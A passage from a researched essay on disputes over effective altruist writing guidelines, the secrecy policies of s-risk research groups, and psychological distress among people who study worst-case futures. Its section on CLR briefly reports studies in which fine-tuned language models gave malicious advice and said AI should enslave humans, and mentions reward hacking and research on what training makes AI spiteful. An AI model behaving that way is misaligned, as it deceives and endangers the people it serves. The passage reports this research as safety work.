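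Knutsson asked EAF similar questions, including whether Beckstead had wanted it to recommend his own doctoral dissertation. According to Knutsson's (2019) summary, Torges first replied that he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson paraphrases all these replies because nobody gave him permission to quote them. He wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no answer by the end of the month.

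Their refusal to answer is not an admission, since organizations often keep grant negotiations confidential and Knutsson had already accused these two in public. But he was asking about a possible restriction on research, and if the true answer was "no", they could easily have said so.

Some of Knutsson's questions have answers in the documents. EAF wrote in December that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines, and its text includes examples that he wrote. Open Philanthropy endorsed Beckstead's own document, and anyone who wanted to share it had to ask one of the organization's employees. One of the two contacts for reports of violence was Claire Zabel, who had investigated the grant with Beckstead. No document shows whether Beckstead shaped the advice to write less about a negative future, though Knutsson gathered from a conversation that he was involved in it.

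The reading list is easier to check. Vollmer and colleagues suggest seven texts on moral questions, and at least five of them, including Beckstead's dissertation, have an author who wrote or endorsed the companion document. Knutsson sees this as part of a habit of citing allies and gives another example, a syllabus from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Three of the seven texts in its section on the far future were by CEA trustees, and none of the seven defended a pessimistic view.

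His complaint about the syllabus is stronger than his complaint about the guidelines, because a syllabus should introduce students to a debate. The guidelines were for authors who already held suffering-focused views and needed opposing arguments to cite. Beckstead's dissertation is an obvious choice, since it argues that a long human future would have astronomically great expected value. Beckstead also shared four introductions to s-risks that EAF had recommended, so each side was recommending the other's work. Still, authors who followed both lists would mostly have cited people from one small circle.

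### Whether fear of violence was the real reason

Knutsson thinks the people behind the guidelines were probably worried specifically about killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future, not just about an extremist killing people. He argues that Beckstead, Bostrom, Ord and William MacAskill have promoted moral views that could also justify killing, for instance to replace humanity with happier beings. He reasons that if talk about ethics worried them so much, they would presumably have been more careful about what they said themselves. He also suggests that they may have exaggerated the danger to weaken a competing view.

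People who think extinction would be the worst catastrophe will naturally worry most about violence meant to cause it. That worry comes from their values, but it is still a worry about violence, so the first part of Knutsson's argument doesn't show that they were insincere. He has no direct evidence for the second part.

His comparison does show that the two documents treat dangerous ideas differently. Vollmer and colleagues worried about people who expect a bad future and are willing to act alone. Someone who is also willing to act alone, but expects an astronomically good future if humanity survives, might also decide that violence is justified against anyone who seems to endanger that future. Beckstead recognized this kind of risk and asked authors on his side to bring up ideas that discourage extremism, such as moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse, because naive consequentialist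 thinking can cause real harm. But unlike EAF, which asked its side to write less about how bad the future might be, he didn't ask them to write less about how good it might be.

The difference may be justified. Destroying things is easier than building them, and a person who wants humanity to survive has less reason to commit mass murder than one who doesn't. But neither document makes this argument, and without it the rule looks partisan, even if nobody intended it to be.

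### EAF's account and the argument over fairness

EAF described the guidelines as part of a longer effort to work with people who focus on extinction. The two groups had hardly collaborated until 2018, and EAF believed that its research received less attention as a result. By its own account, EAF had asked others for feedback and decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on preventing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It also felt responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritize s-risks through its writing would share its "commitment against violence".

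EAF admitted its mistakes over feedback and late publication, but it did not accept that the guidelines suppressed anyone's views. The text that Knutsson criticized already included the sentence "We do not ask you to lie or distort your views". Knutsson suspects that EAF softened other passages between July and September in response to his criticism. He couldn't check, because EAF wouldn't send him the July version.

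A commenter on EAF's announcement at first thought the arrangement was a one-sided compromise "in return for grants". After hearing about Beckstead's half, the commenter called it "a pretty good deal overall", but soon had doubts. Writers focused on extinction would be mentioning risks they already considered terrible, while writers focused on suffering would have to stress moral uncertainty, cite arguments against their own values and avoid framings such as "world destruction". The commenter thought the arrangement might benefit research on s-risks but still be a loss for anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

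EAF replied that both documents ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments while representing their own views honestly. It added that balanced writing would persuade more people within effective altruism, where its recent workshops and drafts had received much more engagement than its earlier advocacy. It was less sure this was true outside the movement. Most of the people it had consulted were in favour, and it promised to ask again when it revised the guidelines.

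The commenter partly accepted this. An author who expects happiness to outweigh suffering by a wide margin might not otherwise spend any time on s-risks, so asking them to discuss s-risks is a substantial request. But one side gained attention for a practical problem while the other gained protection for a moral view, so whether the trade was fair depends on how much a person cares about each. EAF could reasonably accept the trade for itself, because it cared more about preventing s-risks than about winning an argument about ethics. It had less standing to accept it for philosophers such as Knutsson, whose work was that argument. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that they didn't presume to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views, but they still asked everyone to follow the agreement.

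The commenter also suggested having two organizations, one to research s-risks and one to argue openly for suffering-focused views. Something like this happened. By the end of 2020, Tobias Baumann was working at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has published a point-by-point critique of Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism.

### How effective altruists received the complaint

Most of the reaction to Knutsson's essay was unfavourable. In the EA Forum thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called the essay "a trumped up and petty drama piece" and considered guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "very reasonable". He also criticized Knutsson for barely trying to verify his claims or give the people he accused a chance to reply. One of Knutsson's defenders pointed out that MacAskill, one of the accused, had profiled Hurford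 in a book. Hurford answered that he gained nothing from helping MacAskill. Another commenter, who had never met anyone mentioned in the essay, objected to Knutsson publishing confidential correspondence. Another thought that a better-researched essay a third as long could have been valuable.

Knutsson said he didn't ask people first because he didn't expect honest answers, was concerned for his safety, and lacked the time. The criticism is fair for some of his other accusations, one of which he had to correct. It is weaker for his claims about the guidelines, because he quotes dated messages, separates his impressions from what he knows, and later put his questions to both organizations. Commenters said little about the grant, perhaps because Knutsson expanded that part of the essay afterwards. In a later essay, Knutsson (2022) repeated the charge of secrecy but added nothing new about the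 grant.

Knutsson was still able to publish, and the paper appeared under its original title. In March 2025 a post on the EA Forum, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, recommended his new journal article, which discusses how reducing extinction risk might conflict with reducing s-risks. But Knutsson had a university post and had already left FRI, so a funder's preferences affected him less than most. If the guidelines discouraged anyone, it was probably people who wanted grants and so never wrote their papers.

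### Safety rules written by one side of a debate

A drug company might sincerely fear that patients will stop taking a life-saving medicine if they read about a rare side effect. Doctors would still want to know if the company had asked the scientists it funds to write about the side effect less often, because readers unaware of the request would misinterpret how rarely the scientists mention it.

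The same thing can happen in a philosophical debate. Suppose that 100 people write about the long-term future and 30 of them expect it to be bad overall. If half of the pessimists stop writing about it, readers see 15 pessimists among 85 authors, or about 18% instead of 30%. EAF's guidelines would have made this worse because they also suggest telling readers how widely effective altruists accept the opposing arguments, and that acceptance looks wider when pessimists stay quiet. Eventually the researchers themselves may be misled.

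Funders can still refuse to pay for work they consider dangerous, such as essays that recommend extinction. It is a problem when a foundation pays people who disagree with it to express their view less, particularly if readers don't know. The safety argument also has to meet a higher standard when the person making it would prefer the view to disappear for other reasons. Vollmer and colleagues cite no research on what moves people to violence, so their advice rests on the judgement of people with a stake in the matter.

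Publishing such rules is the easiest safeguard, because readers who know that some authors avoid discussing how bad the future could be won't mistake their silence for optimism. EAF had used its guidelines for about nine months before it published them.

Open Philanthropy could have disclosed any conditions in one sentence on the grant page, saying either that it had asked EAF to write guidelines or that the grant did not depend on them. It could also have assigned the grant to an investigator who wasn't negotiating with EAF over what its authors should write. Open Philanthropy would still have had influence, but this would have kept the funding decision separate from the argument about ethics.

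Neither side can judge impartially whether writing pessimistically about the future is dangerous enough to justify discouraging it, so outside review would help. Researchers who study extremism would be better placed to answer that question than EAF or its funder, and philosophers with no grants from the movement could judge whether the rules treated both sides equally. Exempting scholarly publications would also have addressed the concern that Knutsson, and apparently GPI, had as academics. Journals already have reviewers to catch one-sided arguments.

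Even with these safeguards, researchers would know what their funder likes to read. Several funders with different values would protect them better. By 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk had found other donors, but it warned that it might face serious difficulties without continued support from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk were advising that same funder on which grants to make.

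## What suffering-risk organizations publish and what they keep private

Neither the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) nor the Center for Reducing Suffering seems to have published a policy on what research to withhold. The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes more freely than CLR, which says it keeps much of its work private because drawing attention to suffering risks could do harm. But a lot of CLR's private work was unfinished or meant for a few colleagues, so outsiders can't tell how much it has withheld for safety.

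### CLR's stated reason

In a footnote to its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it considers "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful" and that it therefore leaves much of its research unpublished. It had given the same explanation a year earlier. It admitted that this made it hard to write an informative public review of its progress.

The footnote describes an attention hazard. By this reasoning, even a paper with no dangerous details could do harm by making people think about s-risks, while a technical paper on bargaining between AI systems might be fine if little of it is about suffering. CLR hasn't publicly explained how it applies this reasoning to a particular paper, or who decides.

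The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains that it gets comments on its work by submitting papers to journals and conferences and asking outside researchers to read drafts. These readers help CLR judge the quality of the research, but CLR doesn't say that they also judge whether it is safe to publish.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity, says its constitution lists publishing the "useful results" of its research to the general public among its activities. The word "useful" presumably leaves it a good deal of discretion over what to publish.

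### Unfinished drafts and deliberate secrecy

In 2019 CLR's predecessor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), circulated nine internal articles and working papers to participants in its research workshops. In the review that reported this, EAF listed its research output among its mistakes because, although it was satisfied with its internal drafts, it had produced less writing than planned "for publication, or at least for sharing with peers". Its regret suggests that it did not hold back most of this work because it was dangerous.

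The way the organization shared the papers also suggests that they were mostly drafts circulated for comment rather than documents it needed to keep secret. One of its three workshops that year brought together 21 researchers from organizations including DeepMind and OpenAI. If all 21 received a paper and each had a 95% chance of keeping it confidential, the chance that nobody leaked it was only about 34%.

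Later reviews also mix the two explanations. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described its successes in 2020 as mostly internal progress and new capacity, and said this had laid the groundwork for more publications in 2021. In 2022 it had not shared "a significant majority" of its research on AI conflict with the intended audience, but much of that research was still in progress. Two other researchers had many ideas to write up, and CLR regretted not publishing more of them. It gave a similar account of its work in 2025.

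| Work that CLR or EAF kept private | What it said about the work | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine papers, 2019 | Circulated to workshop participants | Drafts |
| Research on malevolence, 2020 | Planned to publish parts of it the next year | Partly unfinished, otherwise unclear |
| Research on AI conflict, 2022 | Much of it in progress | Unfinished, with some withheld for safety |
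| Research on what training makes AI spiteful, 2025 | "Not yet published" | Unclear |
| A manual on avoiding mistakes in acausal trade, 2025 | Wrote summaries for collaborators | Small audience |
| Research on when to act against s-risks, 2025 | Mostly non-public, used to guide its other work | Internal use |

The research on spiteful AI is probably the easiest for a malicious person to use, because it is about how to produce a harmful trait. But the phrase "not yet" suggests that CLR intends to publish it.

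### Research that outsiders can assess

The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its plans for 2025 that it would spend most of its research effort on an "externally legible" programme of experiments with language models. It expected many promising ways of reducing s-risks to depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. It wanted to learn to work with these groups and to become known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year. It did not say that it had changed its mind about the dangers of publicity.

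The programme studies how AI models acquire malicious personalities. CLR staff contributed to a paper on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice and said AI should enslave humans. OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work. CLR also led research on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to show a bad trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. Anthropic found that a version of this remedy reduced the harm from reward hacking.

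CLR could not have got these independent tests if it had kept the research private. However, a malicious person could use the published method to make a model worse. CLR's collaborators were evidently willing to take that risk, and a version of the paper later appeared in *Nature*. So CLR doesn't withhold everything that might help somebody build a malicious AI. Experiments on insecure code may draw less attention to s-risks than an essay about astronomical suffering, which would fit CLR's stated reason for keeping some work private.

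The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists 139 outputs from 2009 to 2026 on its *Research* page. CLR says it released twelve research reports in 2021, but it also said at the time that much of its work remained unpublished. Outsiders cannot determine what fraction of its research is public.

### How surrogate goals became public

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld wrote an unpublished proposal in 2016, while working at CLR, to give AI systems a harmless extra goal for extortionists to threaten. Tobias Baumann made the idea public in a 2017 blog post, calling it "surrogate goals". (CLR's review of 2022 dates the post to 2018.) Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented a formal and more general version at a workshop in 2020 and published it in 2021.

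CLR gives no reason for either delay, though it says that much of the conceptual work behind the formal paper took place before 2019. The second delay may have been ordinary, since Oesterheld had moved to Duke University by 2020 and turning an idea into theorems takes time. The first is harder to explain, but it lasted only a year or two, and the blog post was then a runner-up for an AI alignment prize. If CLR had considered the idea dangerous, it probably wouldn't have let the post compete.

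Surrogate goals protect an agent only if extortionists know about them, which was also a good reason to publish the idea. Secrecy would not have kept it from everyone, because Yudkowsky, according to CLR, independently proposed something similar.

Publishing the idea allowed others to examine it. In 2021 Vojta Kovarik wrote a formal treatment of objections to it, and by 2026 researchers were testing it on language models. In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on how AI companies might adopt safe Pareto improvements, the more general version of the idea. Outside participants persuaded the Center to put more work into clarifying the concepts and testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and in April it published a new research agenda that took this feedback into account.

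### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering also has no public rule on withholding research. Its *Strategic Plan* says it will pass its results to interested groups, such as effective altruists and animal advocates, in the hope that they will act on them. The center publishes a chart of how its work is supposed to reduce suffering, including its confidence in each step. In a 2022 appeal for donations, it promised to be "fully transparent about our values and our strategy", which is narrower than a promise to publish all its research.

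The closest thing to a safety rule is the Center for Reducing Suffering's general principle that it should take care not to cause more harm than it prevents. The Center doesn't say how this applies to publications.

In practice the Center for Reducing Suffering is fairly open. It gives away books on s-risks, according to its *Start Here* page, and in 2026 it was running an online course on suffering-focused ethics. Its *Essay contest* invited the public to write about space expansion and future suffering. The center wants to better understand how space governance could help reduce suffering, but a public contest also draws attention to s-risks, which worries CLR.

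Baumann co-founded one of the two organizations and has served on the other's board, so they are not rivals. Some of the difference between them may come from their subjects, because a book about ethics is less likely to contain a usable method than an experiment on AI is. But if readers can learn about s-risks from another organization's free book, CLR's caution keeps private only the ideas that nobody else has published.

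### Explicit procedures in other fields

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. The US has long treated information about nuclear weapons similarly. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* calls this information "born secret" because it is classified from the start and officials can release it only after a formal evaluation. The Partnership, which develops guidance on AI, considers policies that simply restrict publication undesirable.

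An organization that keeps information secret by default still needs someone to decide on exceptions. Conjecture, an AI safety company, set out a procedure for this in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covered only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI. The policy classed every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only chosen groups could know about a private one. A coordinator had access to everything, and the company would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose.

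Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 4%.

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the coordinator would normally agree. To move a project from private to public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. If a project had five members and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a harmless release about 41% of the time. Conjecture planned to review the policy every three months and to write better guidelines for choosing between the levels after trying it out.

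The most detailed procedure comes from biosecurity. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, describe it in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. It works like this:

1. Before submitting a proposal, researchers fill in a short form asking whether the project might produce hazardous information. If it might, they describe the harm, who could cause it, how to reduce it and what benefits the information could bring.
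2. Managers decide whether the project can go ahead. They can ask a review board of internal and outside experts for advice.
3. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through, the researchers answer 16 more detailed questions. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5.
4. Managers use the average scores to place the project in a risk group, and weigh the result against its benefits.
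5. The researchers repeat the assessment at the end, before publication, in case they have discovered something unexpected.

The four standard outcomes are carrying on as normal, publishing without the hazardous details, sharing the results only with people who need them, and not doing the research. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences would normally go ahead, but the researchers would publish the results without the methods or sensitive data.

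### Whether RAND's procedure would suit s-risks

RAND designed the procedure for information that somebody could use, with little or no modification, to do harm. One of its examples is an al-Qaeda leader who started an anthrax programme in 2001 and copied methods from scientific journal articles. Leaving the methods out of those articles might have slowed him down.

It would help much less with s-risks, where the hazard is often the general idea. An essay arguing that an extortionist could threaten to create suffering minds has no methods section to remove. If the danger is that a reader will turn to violence, the author needs to add material, such as an explanation of why violence would increase suffering. None of the four standard outcomes involves adding material, although reviewers can devise other precautions.

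The procedure would also hardly distinguish between s-risk papers, because most would get the lowest score for likelihood and the highest for consequences. Atanda and colleagues warn that their method is least reliable for unlikely but severe harms, because it treats a 0.01% chance the same as a 1% chance, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. They recommend estimating expected harm more directly in such cases, but nobody knows the probabilities of s-risks well enough to do that with any confidence.

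The rest of the procedure could still be useful because it would require authors to say which hazard they have in mind. The first form takes less than 30 minutes and the second about an hour, so completing both twice for 20 projects a year would take at most about 60 hours, which is manageable even for a small organization. The managers make the final decision, but a written assessment gives outside reviewers something specific to disagree with.

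Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymous summaries or statistics. CLR could report each year how many papers it withheld for safety, how many were unfinished and how many it wrote for a small audience. These counts would answer the main question its reviews leave open without revealing any of the ideas.

### What secrecy costs

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), an essay by someone who had worked at Conjecture, is the fullest criticism of secrecy among AI safety researchers. It describes people who believed they had discovered a dangerous way to improve AI and so told almost nobody. When the author later heard the ideas, many had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. The people who came up with them had rarely searched the literature properly because they didn't intend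 to pursue the ideas.

Conjecture itself recognized that people need to share information to avoid duplicating projects. Duplication may be less of a problem for s-risks because so few people work on them that a new idea is less likely to have been published already. But there are also fewer people who could notice a mistake. Yudkowsky independently came up with a version of surrogate goals, so duplication can happen even in a small field, though it isn't clear that secrecy caused it or that it wasted much time.

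Secrecy also makes people rely on insiders. In biosecurity, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that people end discussions by crying "Info hazard!" without giving reasons, because the reasons might be hazardous too. The 2023 essay adds that claiming to have a dangerous idea brings status, and nobody can show that the claim is exaggerated while the idea stays secret. A manager can also avoid criticism by citing a secret reason. The essay draws on personal observation and doesn't estimate how often any of this happens.

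CLR's donors face a mild version of this problem. In 2022, CLR asked for at least $750,000, though it had shared only a minority of its work on AI conflict that year. It offered testimonials from people who knew its research well. One former employee wrote that the best thinking about s-risks happened at CLR, while Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, credited it with occasional "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". Donors had little way to tell which assessment was more accurate.

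Newcomers probably lose the most, because they don't know whom to ask for a private draft. In 2022 CLR had individual contact with over 150 potential contributors and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable. It expected the community's growth to stay slow without broader outreach, and said its caution limited the outreach it could do. But it was also short of staff and money, so we can't attribute the slow growth to caution alone.

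Nobody seems to have measured these costs, and publishing doesn't always avoid them. CLR's main series of posts on AI conflict in 2022 received little engagement, although outside researchers had given positive feedback on the drafts. So private circulation can sometimes draw more criticism than a public post, if the readers are willing to disagree.

In a 2026 guide to testing whether AI models would reject safe Pareto improvements, CLR published its general approach and plans but kept the code repository private, offering access to people who wanted to collaborate. A newcomer can at least find out that the project exists and whom to contact, which was not possible with the nine papers from 2019.

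## Distress among people who think about worst-case futures

Some people who read about s-risks or acausal extortion become badly distressed, and a few have described this in public. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is. A 2026 survey of people working on global problems found that most of them struggled psychologically, but it did not measure exposure to s-risks, and academics report many of the same troubles. So it is hard to say how much of the distress comes from the ideas, the kind of people who seek them out, or their jobs. We know more about what keeps obsessive fears going. Repeated reassurance, for example, can make them worse.

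### Frightened readers on LessWrong

One LessWrong user who had been preoccupied with s-risks for more than a month asked the forum for other points of view. The user feared that a superintelligent AI would torture humanity forever, but could not say why it would. Because experts disagree about whether we will be able to control AI, the user thought nobody could rule this out, and found even a one-in-a-billion chance of something so bad intolerable.

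The user's fear was for people alive today, which makes it closer to the fear behind Roko's basilisk than to most of what s-risk researchers study.

Several people answered kindly. One explained that the user's body was reacting as if the danger were present, and suggested breathing more slowly and taking a break from what triggered the anxiety. Another thought that evolution has made us worriers, so the user was probably paying too much attention to the worst outcomes and too little to the best. The user found this helpful, but in the same reply raised a new fear that language models, which sometimes say they are in pain, might one day want revenge. Other answers were less soothing. One reader suggested that the user might already be living in a digital resurrection of humanity. People on a forum like LessWrong enjoy exploring strange possibilities, but hearing more of them may not help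 a frightened person.

The post also discussed suicide. One person replied that the user had no reason to give up their life over a risk that nobody understands. Anyone who has such thoughts can get help now from a crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services, without first settling any question about AI.

Another user asked for a single clear argument against worrying about acausal extortion. It had to be more persuasive than the usual reasons for refusing "Pascal's mugger", an imaginary stranger who demands your wallet and threatens enormous harm that he almost certainly can't carry out. People in these discussions often answer that we know almost nothing about how a superintelligence would make decisions, so we can't tell what it would want from us. One worried user objected that nobody can predict a chess program's exact moves either, but we can still guess that it would give up a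 pawn rather than its queen.

That is a fair objection to the claim that ignorance makes every possibility equally likely. But we can make the guess about chess because we know the rules and what the program is trying to do, and we know neither about an imagined extortionist. In a similar exchange, a reader argued that there are many possible superintelligences, and that helping to create one makes the others less likely. The worried person suggested that all the superintelligences without human values might form a coalition. The reader eventually complained that they were going in circles.

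In *Is acausal extortion possible*, one user advised another, who was worried, to be on a stable footing before approaching such questions. The worried user thanked them and asked for arguments that would still hold if all possible worlds are real.

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator writes that about once a month, a new user posts about the basilisk or something like it. In the past, people often explained why there was no need to worry, and the user would then ask about an "edge case" the explanation had not covered. One post a month is about a dozen people a year, but we can't turn this into a rate because we don't know how many people read about the subject or how many worry without posting.

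### Jessica Taylor's account of working at MIRI

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes a psychotic episode that began in October 2017. She believed that she was intrinsically evil, had destroyed significant parts of the world and was in a hell of her own creation. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, then had months of severe depression. She also had suicidal thoughts. At least three other people in the social circle around MIRI and CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, had also needed psychiatric hospital care.

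In her follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor explains how her delusions resembled her work. Colleagues seriously discussed AI systems that would do the opposite of what humans value, and "hellscapes" that might result from an AI that only partly understood human values. It could seem important to imagine being the person who creates the worst possible AI, to avoid becoming that person. Taylor concludes that thinking about extreme torture by AI was part of her job.

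But she thinks the main problem was having to think about these ideas while being mostly unable to talk about them, rather than the ideas themselves. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, and kept some mathematics about extortion secret. The best example she remembers of its leaders looking after her mental health in this respect was an offer to send her to someone who could teach her to keep secrets. She has since felt healthier and calmer the more she has talked about her experiences, and hasn't found that doing so harms the people she tells.

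The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed Taylor's explanation, saying she had left out a group of MIRI's critics to which she belonged. He said that the man at its centre encouraged people to distrust institutions and take psychedelic drugs, and that this had led to several cases of psychosis. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point. He later added that he had talked to the man, and that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community but disagreed about its cause.

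Taylor had already written that psychedelics were involved in her episode. She replied that she had been taking them before she talked much with this man, and that discussing problems at work with him had been a relief. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew him well also denied that he was the main cause. Nate Soares, Taylor's former manager, thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations.

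We can't settle the cause from these accounts. Taylor was thinking about hell, keeping secrets, taking psychedelics, losing sleep and falling out with colleagues in the same period, and she wrote about it four years later. Her work evidently supplied much of the content of her delusions, but that is weak evidence that the work made her ill, because people with psychosis often build delusions out of whatever surrounds them. Still, her account is a reason to doubt that secrecy protects people from disturbing ideas, because MIRI's rules prevented her from discussing some of her worries with the colleagues who would have understood them best.

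### The 2026 survey

The most detailed figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, ran with his team for an 80,000 Hours podcast. They surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement. According to 80,000 Hours, about 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

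The survey asked whether people's work caused them psychological difficulties, how serious these were and what had helped. Respondents picked their problems from a list, and the median respondent picked six. More than half (52%) said that these problems reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the other main results:

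| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg concludes that the usual problem is chronic strain in people who can still function.

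With only 80 respondents, the margin of error on the figure for hopelessness or depression would be about ten percentage points either way, even if the team had chosen people at random. Rodriguez's summary does not explain how the team recruited them, and people who are struggling may be more willing to fill in such a survey. If they were twice as likely to respond as everybody else, a true anxiety rate of 37% would show up as 54%. The survey could also understate distress, because the most burnt-out people may have left the field or ignored the invitation.

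Respondents could choose "anxiety or worry" because of a deadline, a difficult manager or fear of a global catastrophe. The survey did not measure how much they had read or thought about s-risks. Fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks, so probably few or none of the respondents did. The results describe people who try to solve enormous problems, so they are only indirect evidence about people who think about astronomical suffering.

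### Whether academics are just as unhappy

When someone on the EA Forum cited the survey as evidence of a mental health problem in AI safety, a commenter objected that young academics have similar problems. The commenter had used a chatbot to find figures for comparison:

| Problem | 2026 survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
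| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms in one analysis, 39% had symptoms of a disorder in another study |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

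The commenter suspected that people in AI safety find it flattering to attribute their distress to the importance of their work, when long hours and competition for status might explain much of it. If so, ordinary remedies for overwork might help more than remedies for fear of the end of the world.

The questions are too different for an exact comparison. Feeling some anxiety about work is much more common than having clinically significant symptoms, so the gap between 54% and 17% doesn't show that people in AI safety are worse off. If few of Greenberg's respondents had a disorder, they may even have been in better mental health than the PhD students. But the figures show that a field can have high rates of distress even if its work doesn't involve thinking about catastrophe.

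Somebody replied that academics have low pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so if people in AI safety are just as distressed, the subject may be to blame. The original commenter answered that much of the work in AI safety is insecure too. By one estimate, there are about 1,100 full-time jobs at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, while people who run training programmes expect to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. In a dataset of 647 former fellows, about one in five had done more than one such fellowship. This largely answers the reply, though neither side has data to separate the effects of job insecurity from those of the subject.

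### Climate change, nuclear war and images of atrocity

Researchers have studied some similar fears with larger samples or better designs. Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (2021). They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Many people can evidently be distressed by a global danger without working on it. But a one-time survey can't show whether climate change made people anxious or whether anxious people worried more about the climate.

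In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (2004), Poikolainen and colleagues followed Finnish students for five years. Those who had often feared nuclear war as teenagers had roughly twice the odds of a common mental disorder at the end of the study. The fear came before the measured disorder, so it may have contributed to it, but it may also have been an early sign of a temperament that would have led to anxiety or depression anyway.

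People who handle records of atrocity are a closer comparison for researchers who return to a disturbing subject every day. In *Witnessing Images of Extreme Violence*, Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014) studied 116 newsroom journalists who worked with violent pictures and videos sent in by the public. Those who saw such material more often drank more and had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. These outcomes were more closely linked to the frequency of viewing than to its duration.

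S-risk researchers mostly read arguments about hypothetical events, such as papers on bargaining between AI systems, which are very different from videos of killings. The result applies more to people who regularly read or write vivid descriptions of torture. It suggests that they might do better to handle the material in a few planned sessions than to look at a little of it every day.

### Whether the ideas, the people or the jobs are responsible

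The ideas themselves may explain some of the distress, but it must also depend partly on the readers or their circumstances, because the same ideas can excite one person and terrify another. The LessWrong user's life changed after they learned about s-risks, but only about one respondent in five in the forum's 2016 survey had felt any anxiety about Roko's basilisk. Rodriguez remembers a "high" when she first became convinced of existential risks, because she had learned something important and could do something about it. Therapists who treat people in the field told her that this is common, and that a chronic low-level feeling of emergency can develop later.

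People who worry a great deal may also be more likely to seek out and keep reading about the worst possibilities. If, for illustration, 10% of people were prone to obsessive worry and were five times as likely as others to become regular readers about s-risks, they would make up about 36% of regular readers, even if the reading harmed nobody. Researchers who surveyed those readers would find a lot of anxiety and might wrongly blame the topic. Communities that make heavy moral demands of their members may also attract people who already feel guilty.

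Bad working conditions could cause distress whatever the subject of the work. The most common complaint in Greenberg's survey was difficulty switching off from work, and Taylor blamed secrecy and isolation more than the ideas she was thinking about. These causes probably reinforce one another. For example, an anxious person might read about s-risks, take an insecure job to help prevent them, and then be unable to discuss the work with friends or family.

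An experiment could isolate the effect of the ideas. Introductory courses on s-risks sometimes have more applicants than places, or could recruit enough to. The organizers could fill the places by lottery and ask all applicants to complete standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression and obsessive symptoms before the course and six months afterwards. If the participants got worse compared with those who lost the lottery, the course would be responsible. If both groups were unusually anxious from the start and neither changed much, that would suggest that anxious people are more likely to apply.

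With about 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The organizers would have to exclude people in crisis and offer the others support, which would limit what they could learn about the people they are most worried about.

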